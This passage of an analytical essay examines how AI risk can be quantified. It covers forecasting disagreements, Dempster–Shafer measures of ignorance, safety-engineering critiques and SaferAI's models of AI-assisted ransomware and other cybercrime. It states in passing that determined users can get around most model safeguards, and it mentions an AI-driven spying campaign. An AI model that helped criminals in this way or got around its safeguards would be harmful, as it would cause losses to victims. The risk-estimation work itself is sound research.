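The experts' upper quartile is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower quartile. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading each other, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. This is close to what researchers call deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, the right model or the probabilities.

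Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record would not show which forecasters exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she is wrong about only 1 event in 100. Even then her score barely suffers, because a forecast of 1% for an event that doesn't happen scores almost as well as a forecast of 0. An evaluator would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster ahead.

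Those totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so each one's luck adds noise to the comparison. If they answered the same questions, most of that noise would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough under the first rule. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, a little over a thousand would be enough. An evaluator could therefore catch the exaggeration by asking about enough rare events. It is much harder to show that someone who is good at predicting bank failures, for example, is also good at predicting extinction.

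In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, compared participants' estimates of existential risk with their accuracy on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by 2025. It found no significant correlation, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody has earned special trust on the subject.

But the same results count against their advice to prefer the superforecasters if one must choose. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while experts had given 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

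Defenders of forecasting reply that a government can't avoid judging the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a claim about probability even without a number. A reader can't tell how large an increase they expect, or what would change their minds.

A forecast can also be useful without a reference class. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34%. By 11 February they had raised it to 70%, while some commentators were still ruling out an invasion, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This example is weaker support than it looks, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, where forecasters can learn from many earlier wars and crises.

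The better reply is to forecast warning signs as well as extinction. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Nobody can score either estimate. But if the first person gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and the second gives it 80%, events will soon count against one of them. Policymakers can also prepare for the attack without settling the argument about extinction. However, much of the evidence fits both views. We would expect a year without disaster if AI is safe, but also if it becomes dangerous only once it is far more capable.

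### How far the objection reaches cybercrime

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker against an estimate of next year's cybercrime losses. Cyberattacks happen all the time, so analysts have past cases to draw on and can check each forecast within a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the lack of a reference class as "a matter of degree, not kind". They also endorse forecasts of AI's performance and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them.

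Part of the objection still applies to SaferAI. Its uplift figures rest on experts' judgement, and nobody has shown that those experts are good at estimating uplift. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn of a "huge gap between benchmarks and real-world implications", and SaferAI's method uses benchmark scores to estimate what criminals could do. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather measure how people perform their jobs with and without AI. SaferAI considered similar experiments more informative but too expensive.

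The standard of proof also depends on what a government does with the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for less justification for policies that impose little burden, such as preparing for economic disruption. An estimate of cybercrime losses would easily meet the standard for helping a bank decide where to spend its security budget. The same estimate would need much better support to make a developer stop work on a model, as SaferAI's framework could require.

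Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations", this time about AI risk in general. They instead recommended resilience policies, which limit the damage whatever happens, such as early warning systems and help for software developers who want to use AI to defend against attacks. They also complained that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals and other attackers use AI.

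By November 2026 they were putting more emphasis on how much AI could change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still want resilience to become central, but their new research organisation also plans to measure specific benefits and harms. Measurements of harm could supply some of the evidence that uplift estimates now lack.

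### Separating ignorance from chance

A forecaster who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25% may know a great deal about the risk or almost nothing. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that probability works well for uncertainty that comes from chance, but that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes comes from ignorance. Lohn proposes adding numbers that distinguish well-informed estimates from poorly informed ones.

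Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. If someone asks how likely a star is on the next roll, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. If they ask how strongly the evidence supports a star, the answer is 1/6, because you know of only one star among six sides. If they ask how far a star remains possible, the answer is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank.

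Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility, terms from a branch of mathematics known as Dempster–Shafer theory. To calculate them for an expert's opinion, an analyst divides it into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

**Belief = C**

**Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I**

**probability = C / (C + N)**

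The third formula leaves ignorance out altogether, so two very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability.

| | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| An expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| An expert who is almost wholly ignorant | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Suppose two experts would each tell a minister that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 25%. The first has all the relevant knowledge and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely, while the second has almost no evidence either way. If the estimate comes from the second expert, the minister would do well to pay for more research before relying on it.

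Separating these quantities may change how some disagreements about AI look. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction at 0.25, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.0005. Written as [C, N, I], the sceptics' opinion might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the evidence for extinction and disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the groups the questions that would settle this, but Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs differed.

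Ignorance also affects how analysts should combine experts' judgments. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each is ignorant about the rest, the combined evidence gives no support for a catastrophe only when both experts are uninformative. That has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so the combined Belief in a catastrophe is 0.32. If each is instead certain that there is no catastrophe in the remaining cases, the combined Belief falls to about 0.04 under the standard rule. An analyst who recorded only the 15% and the 20% would not know which result to use.

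Lohn acknowledges the drawbacks. Different rules for combining opinions can give different results, and some produce paradoxes. Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and experts have had less practice estimating them than estimating probabilities. The probability formula also gives a catastrophe a probability of 1 if an expert has a trace of evidence for it and none against it, however ignorant that expert is.

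One could also object that SaferAI's ranges already reflect ignorance, because an expert who knows little can give a wide range. Lohn replies that an analyst who uses a probability distribution must choose its shape, such as a bell curve, and that the evidence rarely justifies the choice. SaferAI's analysts make this choice when they fit a curve to each range.

Lohn's numbers would be harder for a regulator to use. If the limit on the probability of a catastrophe is 1%, the ignorant expert's Belief of 0.1% is below it and the Plausibility of 99.7% is far above it, so the outcome would depend on which number the regulator acted on. Lohn notes that high Plausibility might lead governments to act more aggressively. He recommends asking for these numbers alongside a probability, so they may be more useful for deciding what to investigate than for enforcing a limit.

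Lohn thinks the usual probability methods are often appropriate for cyber intrusions, because intrusions are common enough to provide statistics and analysts can trace the steps that lead to them. He adds that much is still unknown about attackers' motives and new methods of attack. By his reasoning, SaferAI's baseline is better supported than its estimates of uplift, which concern AI models that attackers have barely begun to use.

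### Safe for a particular use

Some safety engineers want numerical limits but think AI companies and AI safety organisations are applying safety engineering methods to the wrong thing. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, is mainly about military AI, but its argument applies more widely. Khlaaf and Myers West praise the engineering tradition of stating how often a system may fail. Under one common scheme with four levels, a protective system may fail up to 1 time in 10 when needed at the lowest level, and up to 1 time in 10,000 at the highest.

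A probability of harm needs to refer to a defined system doing a defined job. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements, and no test shows that a "generic" vehicle is safe on the road, in the air and at sea. Khlaaf and Myers West hold that "general" AI safety is equally impossible to assess, because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses, each with its own hazards. A model that does well on a set of puzzles could still be useless or dangerous for choosing military targets.

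Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering without the substance. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. The limit that the system has to meet must already be set. They say Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses a safety case to help set that limit. They make a similar complaint about "red-teaming", which in cybersecurity means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. AI companies use the term for probing a model for harmful answers. An official who recognises these terms may wrongly assume that a system has met the older standards.

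Khlaaf and Myers West also demand that the public set the limits. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy a technical expert's job ends with estimating the risk. Starr did recommend an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life, but he thought elected representatives and regulators, informed by public attitudes, should decide. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now make this decision themselves and justify looser limits by appealing to a race with China. The nuclear precedent is less democratic than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest, since the American core damage figure came from an advisory committee.

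SaferAI agrees with much of this. It also wants regulators to set numerical limits democratically and thinks a capability score is a poor substitute for an estimate of harm. Both sides consider fault trees and similar techniques better than the vague promises in many company policies.

Khlaaf and Myers West disagree with SaferAI about what an analyst can assess. SaferAI studies what criminals might do with a general-purpose model. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that people have always misused technology, including software, and that such broad misuse isn't a hazard in the engineering sense, because an engineering hazard comes from a specific system in a specific setting. They would also object to SaferAI's interim arrangement, in which developers state their own risk tolerance until a regulator does, because it leaves the decision to the people who profit from it.

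SaferAI can reply that its scenarios are fairly specific, because each has its own kind of attacker, target and attack. That answers the objection for a single scenario, but adding up nine scenarios doesn't show that a model is safe in general. A developer who claimed it did would be making the mistake that Khlaaf and Myers West describe.

Khlaaf and Myers West's position does not settle how a developer should decide whether to release a model. A hospital or an army can assess a model for its intended use, but the developer must decide before knowing who will use it or for what, and criminal users will not submit a safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West regard fears about autonomous AI as speculative, but by late 2025 Anthropic had reported the spying campaign in which AI did most of the tactical work. They accept that applying systematic safety methods to capability tests can be constructive.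 Before release, the closest anyone can come to doing so is probably an estimate for one kind of crime, with its assumptions written out.

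## Where the two sides part and what the evidence shows

### Does dividing a risk into steps improve the estimate?

In a 2026 exchange with SaferAI's team, one critic wanted numerical estimates of AI-assisted cybercrime but doubted SaferAI's way of producing them. The team addressed the critic as Fabien, apparently the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, who co-wrote SaferAI's February 2025 framework. As a simpler method, the critic proposed telling cybersecurity experts everything known about a new AI model, then asking them how much damage a year they expect from it. The experts could support their answers with rough calculations, but nobody would calculate the total for them by multiplying estimates of separate steps.

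The critic mainly objected that SaferAI's formula leaves out factors that could each change the total massively. Profitable attacks attract more attempts. Companies that lose a lot of money improve their defences, and attackers run out of easy targets. Software makers can use the same AI to find flaws before criminals do, although the fixes only help customers who install them. An expert asked to estimate the total can allow for all of this, at least roughly.

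SaferAI made some of these omissions on purpose. Its cyber models hold defences constant because the analysts expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. The analysts also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, since determined users can still get around most safeguards. Both assumptions tend to make the estimates too high. Leaving out unknown routes of attack tends to make them too low, so it is hard to tell whether the total is too high or too low.

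SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. Two experts asked for a total may be picturing different attacks without anyone knowing. The team also cited a standard textbook on expert elicitation, which refers to studies from 1988 to 1996 where narrower questions produced better estimates, but it acknowledged that those results may not apply to this kind of model. A defender also can't work out from a total alone which step of the attack to block.

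The team also found that experts agreed more easily on narrow questions. The critic thought this was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions, and I agree. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organisers' formula hides that disagreement. SaferAI's team said it would like to ask experts for both the steps and the total, and use one to correct the other, but had lacked the time and money.

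Part of the answer depends on how errors combine. Suppose an attack has four steps, and the estimate for each could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel out. The exponent then grows only with the square root of the number of steps:

**independent errors: 1.5^√4 = 1.5² = 2.25**

**errors that all go the same way: 1.5⁴ ≈ 5**

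If the best estimate of the attack's chance of success is 3%, the first case gives a range of about 1.3% to 6.8%, and the second gives 0.6% to 15%. An expert who could estimate that chance directly to within a factor of three would do worse than the four-step calculation in the first case and better in the second.

Errors in estimates about AI probably tend to be in the same direction. SaferAI preserves some of this tendency by using one expert's estimates for each simulated draw, but it still draws the values independently within that expert's ranges. If all nine experts share a misconception, the final range won't show it.

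### Can anyone check the cyber estimates?

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied SaferAI's method to nine scenarios, from amateurs diverting a company's invoice payments to a leading state stealing weapons designs. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, during the eight-week, $10,000 exercise described earlier. In that scenario, criminals use ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees, stealing a firm's data, encrypting its files and demanding money. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

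For this scenario's baseline, the analysts assumed that ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, each with a 6.4% chance of success, and that each success causes about $0.8 million of damage. Multiplying these gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of damage a year.

Some of these inputs are shaky. The analysts found a reported average ransom of $106,000 for firms of this size, treated it as a median, and multiplied it by about five, the ratio of mean to median in an earlier survey, to get a mean. They published their working, so readers can check how much this choice matters. Using $106,000 directly would lower the damage per attack by only about 16%, because only about 30% of victims pay and most of the damage is the cost of recovery. The number of groups matters far more, since doubling it doubles the total.

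The analysts also checked whether the baseline was plausible. They scaled up the ransom income of their ten groups to an assumed 3,000 people doing the same work and got about $600 million a year, compared with $813 million of recorded ransom payments worldwide in 2024. This suggests the baseline is roughly the right size, but it doesn't test the estimates of what AI adds.

For those estimates, the most detailed published figures come from the five cybersecurity specialists that SaferAI had a language model play.

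| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-2025 level | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. If a regulator had set a limit of $100 million a year for this crime, a developer couldn't tell from the estimate whether the limit had been exceeded. The most likely value in the first row is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but AI may still add risk, because the distribution's long upper tail puts its mean well above its most likely value.

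The human experts expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated ones, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The two groups gave similar probabilities for the steps of the attack, with the simulated estimates within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower, and these differences multiply. If two factors are each 70% lower, the total is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the human estimate, or about 11 times lower.

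In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues report that switching between Cybench and BountyBench to describe an AI system's ability changed the language model's estimates by at most 3.6 percentage points. The estimates also changed sensibly when the attacker's skill or the victim's defences changed. These tests measure consistency, and consistent estimates can still be wrong. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of how much an AI system would help attackers sometimes fell when the system could solve a harder task as well as all the easier ones.

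In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms, expected losses actually fell when the attackers gained late-2025 AI. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from the shape of their ranges. SaferAI calculates the average of a quantity such as damage like this:

**average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6**

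If the baseline damage has a lowest value of $0.5 million, a most likely value of $1 million and a highest value of $10 million, the average is about $2.4 million. If a simulated expert then raises the most likely value to $1.2 million but lowers the highest to $2 million, the average falls to about $1.2 million. The estimated damage can therefore fall even when the expert thinks the most likely damage is greater. For this reason I would put little weight on the espionage result, especially given the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025.

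The human experts' estimates had problems too. One expert's estimate for an AI-assisted attack was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert hadn't noticed the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people who know they are outliers should. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some hardly adjusted their ranges.

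Some of SaferAI's questions were hard to answer sensibly. It had no benchmark for negotiating a ransom, so it asked experts how likely victims would be to pay if the attackers' AI could solve a given Cybench puzzle. Many of the experts felt unable to estimate the likelihood of payment from the AI's ability to solve a puzzle. They also disagreed about whether AI would bring in new criminals. Some pointed out that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. LockBit, one of the best-known operations, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin.

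SaferAI ran one direct test of its review process. It sent a cybersecurity expert twelve baseline probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is some evidence against a danger that Murray and colleagues themselves list, that reviewers will simply accept what the analysts have written. But the test involved one expert and concerned attacks without AI, where experts have years of incidents to draw on. The uplift estimates can't be tested this way, because nobody knows the right answers.

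The more important test is against real losses, which SaferAI's team has said it hasn't done yet. This will be hard because no public statistic isolates ten particular groups attacking firms of one size, and because ransomware losses vary widely from year to year. In the surveys the analysts used, the average cost of recovering from an attack, across firms of all sizes, rose from $1.8 million in 2023 to about $2.8 million in 2024, then fell to $1.5 million in 2025. Total ransom payments fell by about 36% in 2024. A 50% increase caused by AI could easily go unnoticed among changes this large, though a tenfold increase could not.

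The late-2025 estimates were also probably out of date when SaferAI published them. For Cybench, the analysts used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that had solved 55% of the tasks it was given. For BountyBench, they had to use an older OpenAI model that scored 12.5%, because nobody had added newer models to the public results. SaferAI's curves also end at the hardest task, so two models that solve every task receive the same risk estimate, even if one is far more dangerous. The team is working on adding other evidence, such as simulated networks for AI models to attack and records of real incidents.

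### Do imperfect numbers still help?

Nuclear engineers have had much longer to compare their estimates with events. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted the cores of five reactors, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Counting smaller partial meltdowns would raise the rate. Even without them, it is well above the American limit of one per 10,000 reactor-years, and further above the one per 100,000 that analysts typically estimate for US plants.

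The comparison is a little unfair, because Chernobyl's design was very different from American ones. The United States alone has had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If the rate were WASH-1400's 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one would be about 22%. At 1 in 100,000 it would be about 5%, although that estimate describes plants improved after Three Mile Island. The American record is therefore compatible with WASH-1400's figure and can't confirm the lower one. At Fukushima, a single tsunami knocked out the power supplies that several reactors depended on, the sort of common cause analysts have struggled with since the 1970s.

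The Space Shuttle's record is easier to interpret. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle anywhere from 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 100,000, with the higher estimates of risk coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts used probabilistic methods to reassess the early flights and put the risk at around 1 in 10 per flight, though by then they knew what had gone wrong.

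The managers' figure rested on judgement rather than a full probabilistic assessment, so its failure isn't much of an argument against PRA. A narrower study from 1990 did better. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck analysed the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles for NASA and estimated that about 15% of them accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failure. They also drew attention to insulation falling off the external fuel tank. In 2003, Columbia broke up after a piece of that insulation made a hole in its wing. The insulation hit a carbon panel rather than a tile, but the analysts had identified the right source of danger.

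An analyst can be badly wrong about the total damage and still be right about what to fix. In the ransomware scenario, attackers get into the victim's network 60% of the time. A defence that cut this to 30% would halve the expected damage, from $102 million to $51 million. If there were 50 groups of attackers instead of ten, the damage would fall from $512 million to $256 million, which is still half. The mistake about the number of groups cancels out when comparing two defences against the same attack, but it would change the answer to a regulator who asks whether the damage exceeds $200 million.

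Rankings can still be wrong. Attackers may switch to another method when one becomes harder, and comparing a defence against ransomware with one against espionage requires the total for each. The results so far are also rather inconsistent. AI help in getting into a network was among the most important factors in many of the nine scenarios, but in others it appeared to make attackers less successful. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the estimates may be useful for setting priorities. That seems reasonable for ranking the steps of a single attack, but optimistic for comparing scenarios that rely on simulated experts.

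The nine scenarios leave out other crimes, which can only add to the total, but their sum is a minimum only if the nine estimates aren't too high. They could easily be too high, because they assume fixed defences and unrestricted access.

Using several different models would help reveal such problems. Murray and colleagues describe one alternative, by Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues, that starts from the resources an attack requires instead of from probabilities. It identifies the steps that take at least a tenth of those resources, then estimates how much AI reduces what each step requires. If both methods identified the same step, a defender would have better reason to guard against it, provided the two didn't rely on the same experts and benchmarks.

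In their 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues list the field's open questions, including the use of multiple models, how to validate them and how to keep track of their assumptions. Its authors include Papadatos and Murray of SaferAI, but also Lohn and Wisakanto, who both have doubts about exact probabilities. Jackson and colleagues write that the methods of nuclear and aerospace engineers have "limited utility" for frontier AI, because analysts can't identify in advance most of the ways it might fail. They think progress will depend on independent evaluators and institutions that keep risk models up to date, as well as better mathematics.

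SaferAI has started applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where there are far fewer incidents to learn from. A long period without attacks makes a high annual probability hard to believe. If a kind of attack had a 10% chance of happening each year, there would be only about a 4% chance of going 30 years without one. But we can't use that record to distinguish an annual probability of 1% from one of 0.01%, and it comes from years when attackers didn't have today's AI.

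The probability of losing control of an AI is harder still to estimate, but aviation has a precedent for managing risk without such a number. Engineers don't normally assign a failure probability to an aircraft's software, because software fails whenever conditions expose a design mistake, rather than at random as a worn pump may. Testing is also too slow to demonstrate very low failure rates, since running one copy for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. The industry's standard, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do and sets more objectives for the developer at higher levels: 71 at the top, 26 at the second lowest and none at the lowest.

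This precedent doesn't count against SaferAI's cyber models, which put probabilities on what criminals do with AI rather than on faults in the software. It is more relevant to AI systems that cause harm by their own behaviour. Murray and colleagues point out that loss of control also has no historical rate for experts to adjust, because it can't happen without AI. SaferAI's more qualitative work on loss of control is therefore a sensible departure from its own method. However, aviation's approach would be difficult to copy, because it depends on developers tracing what each part of a program is for, which frontier AI developers can't yet do.
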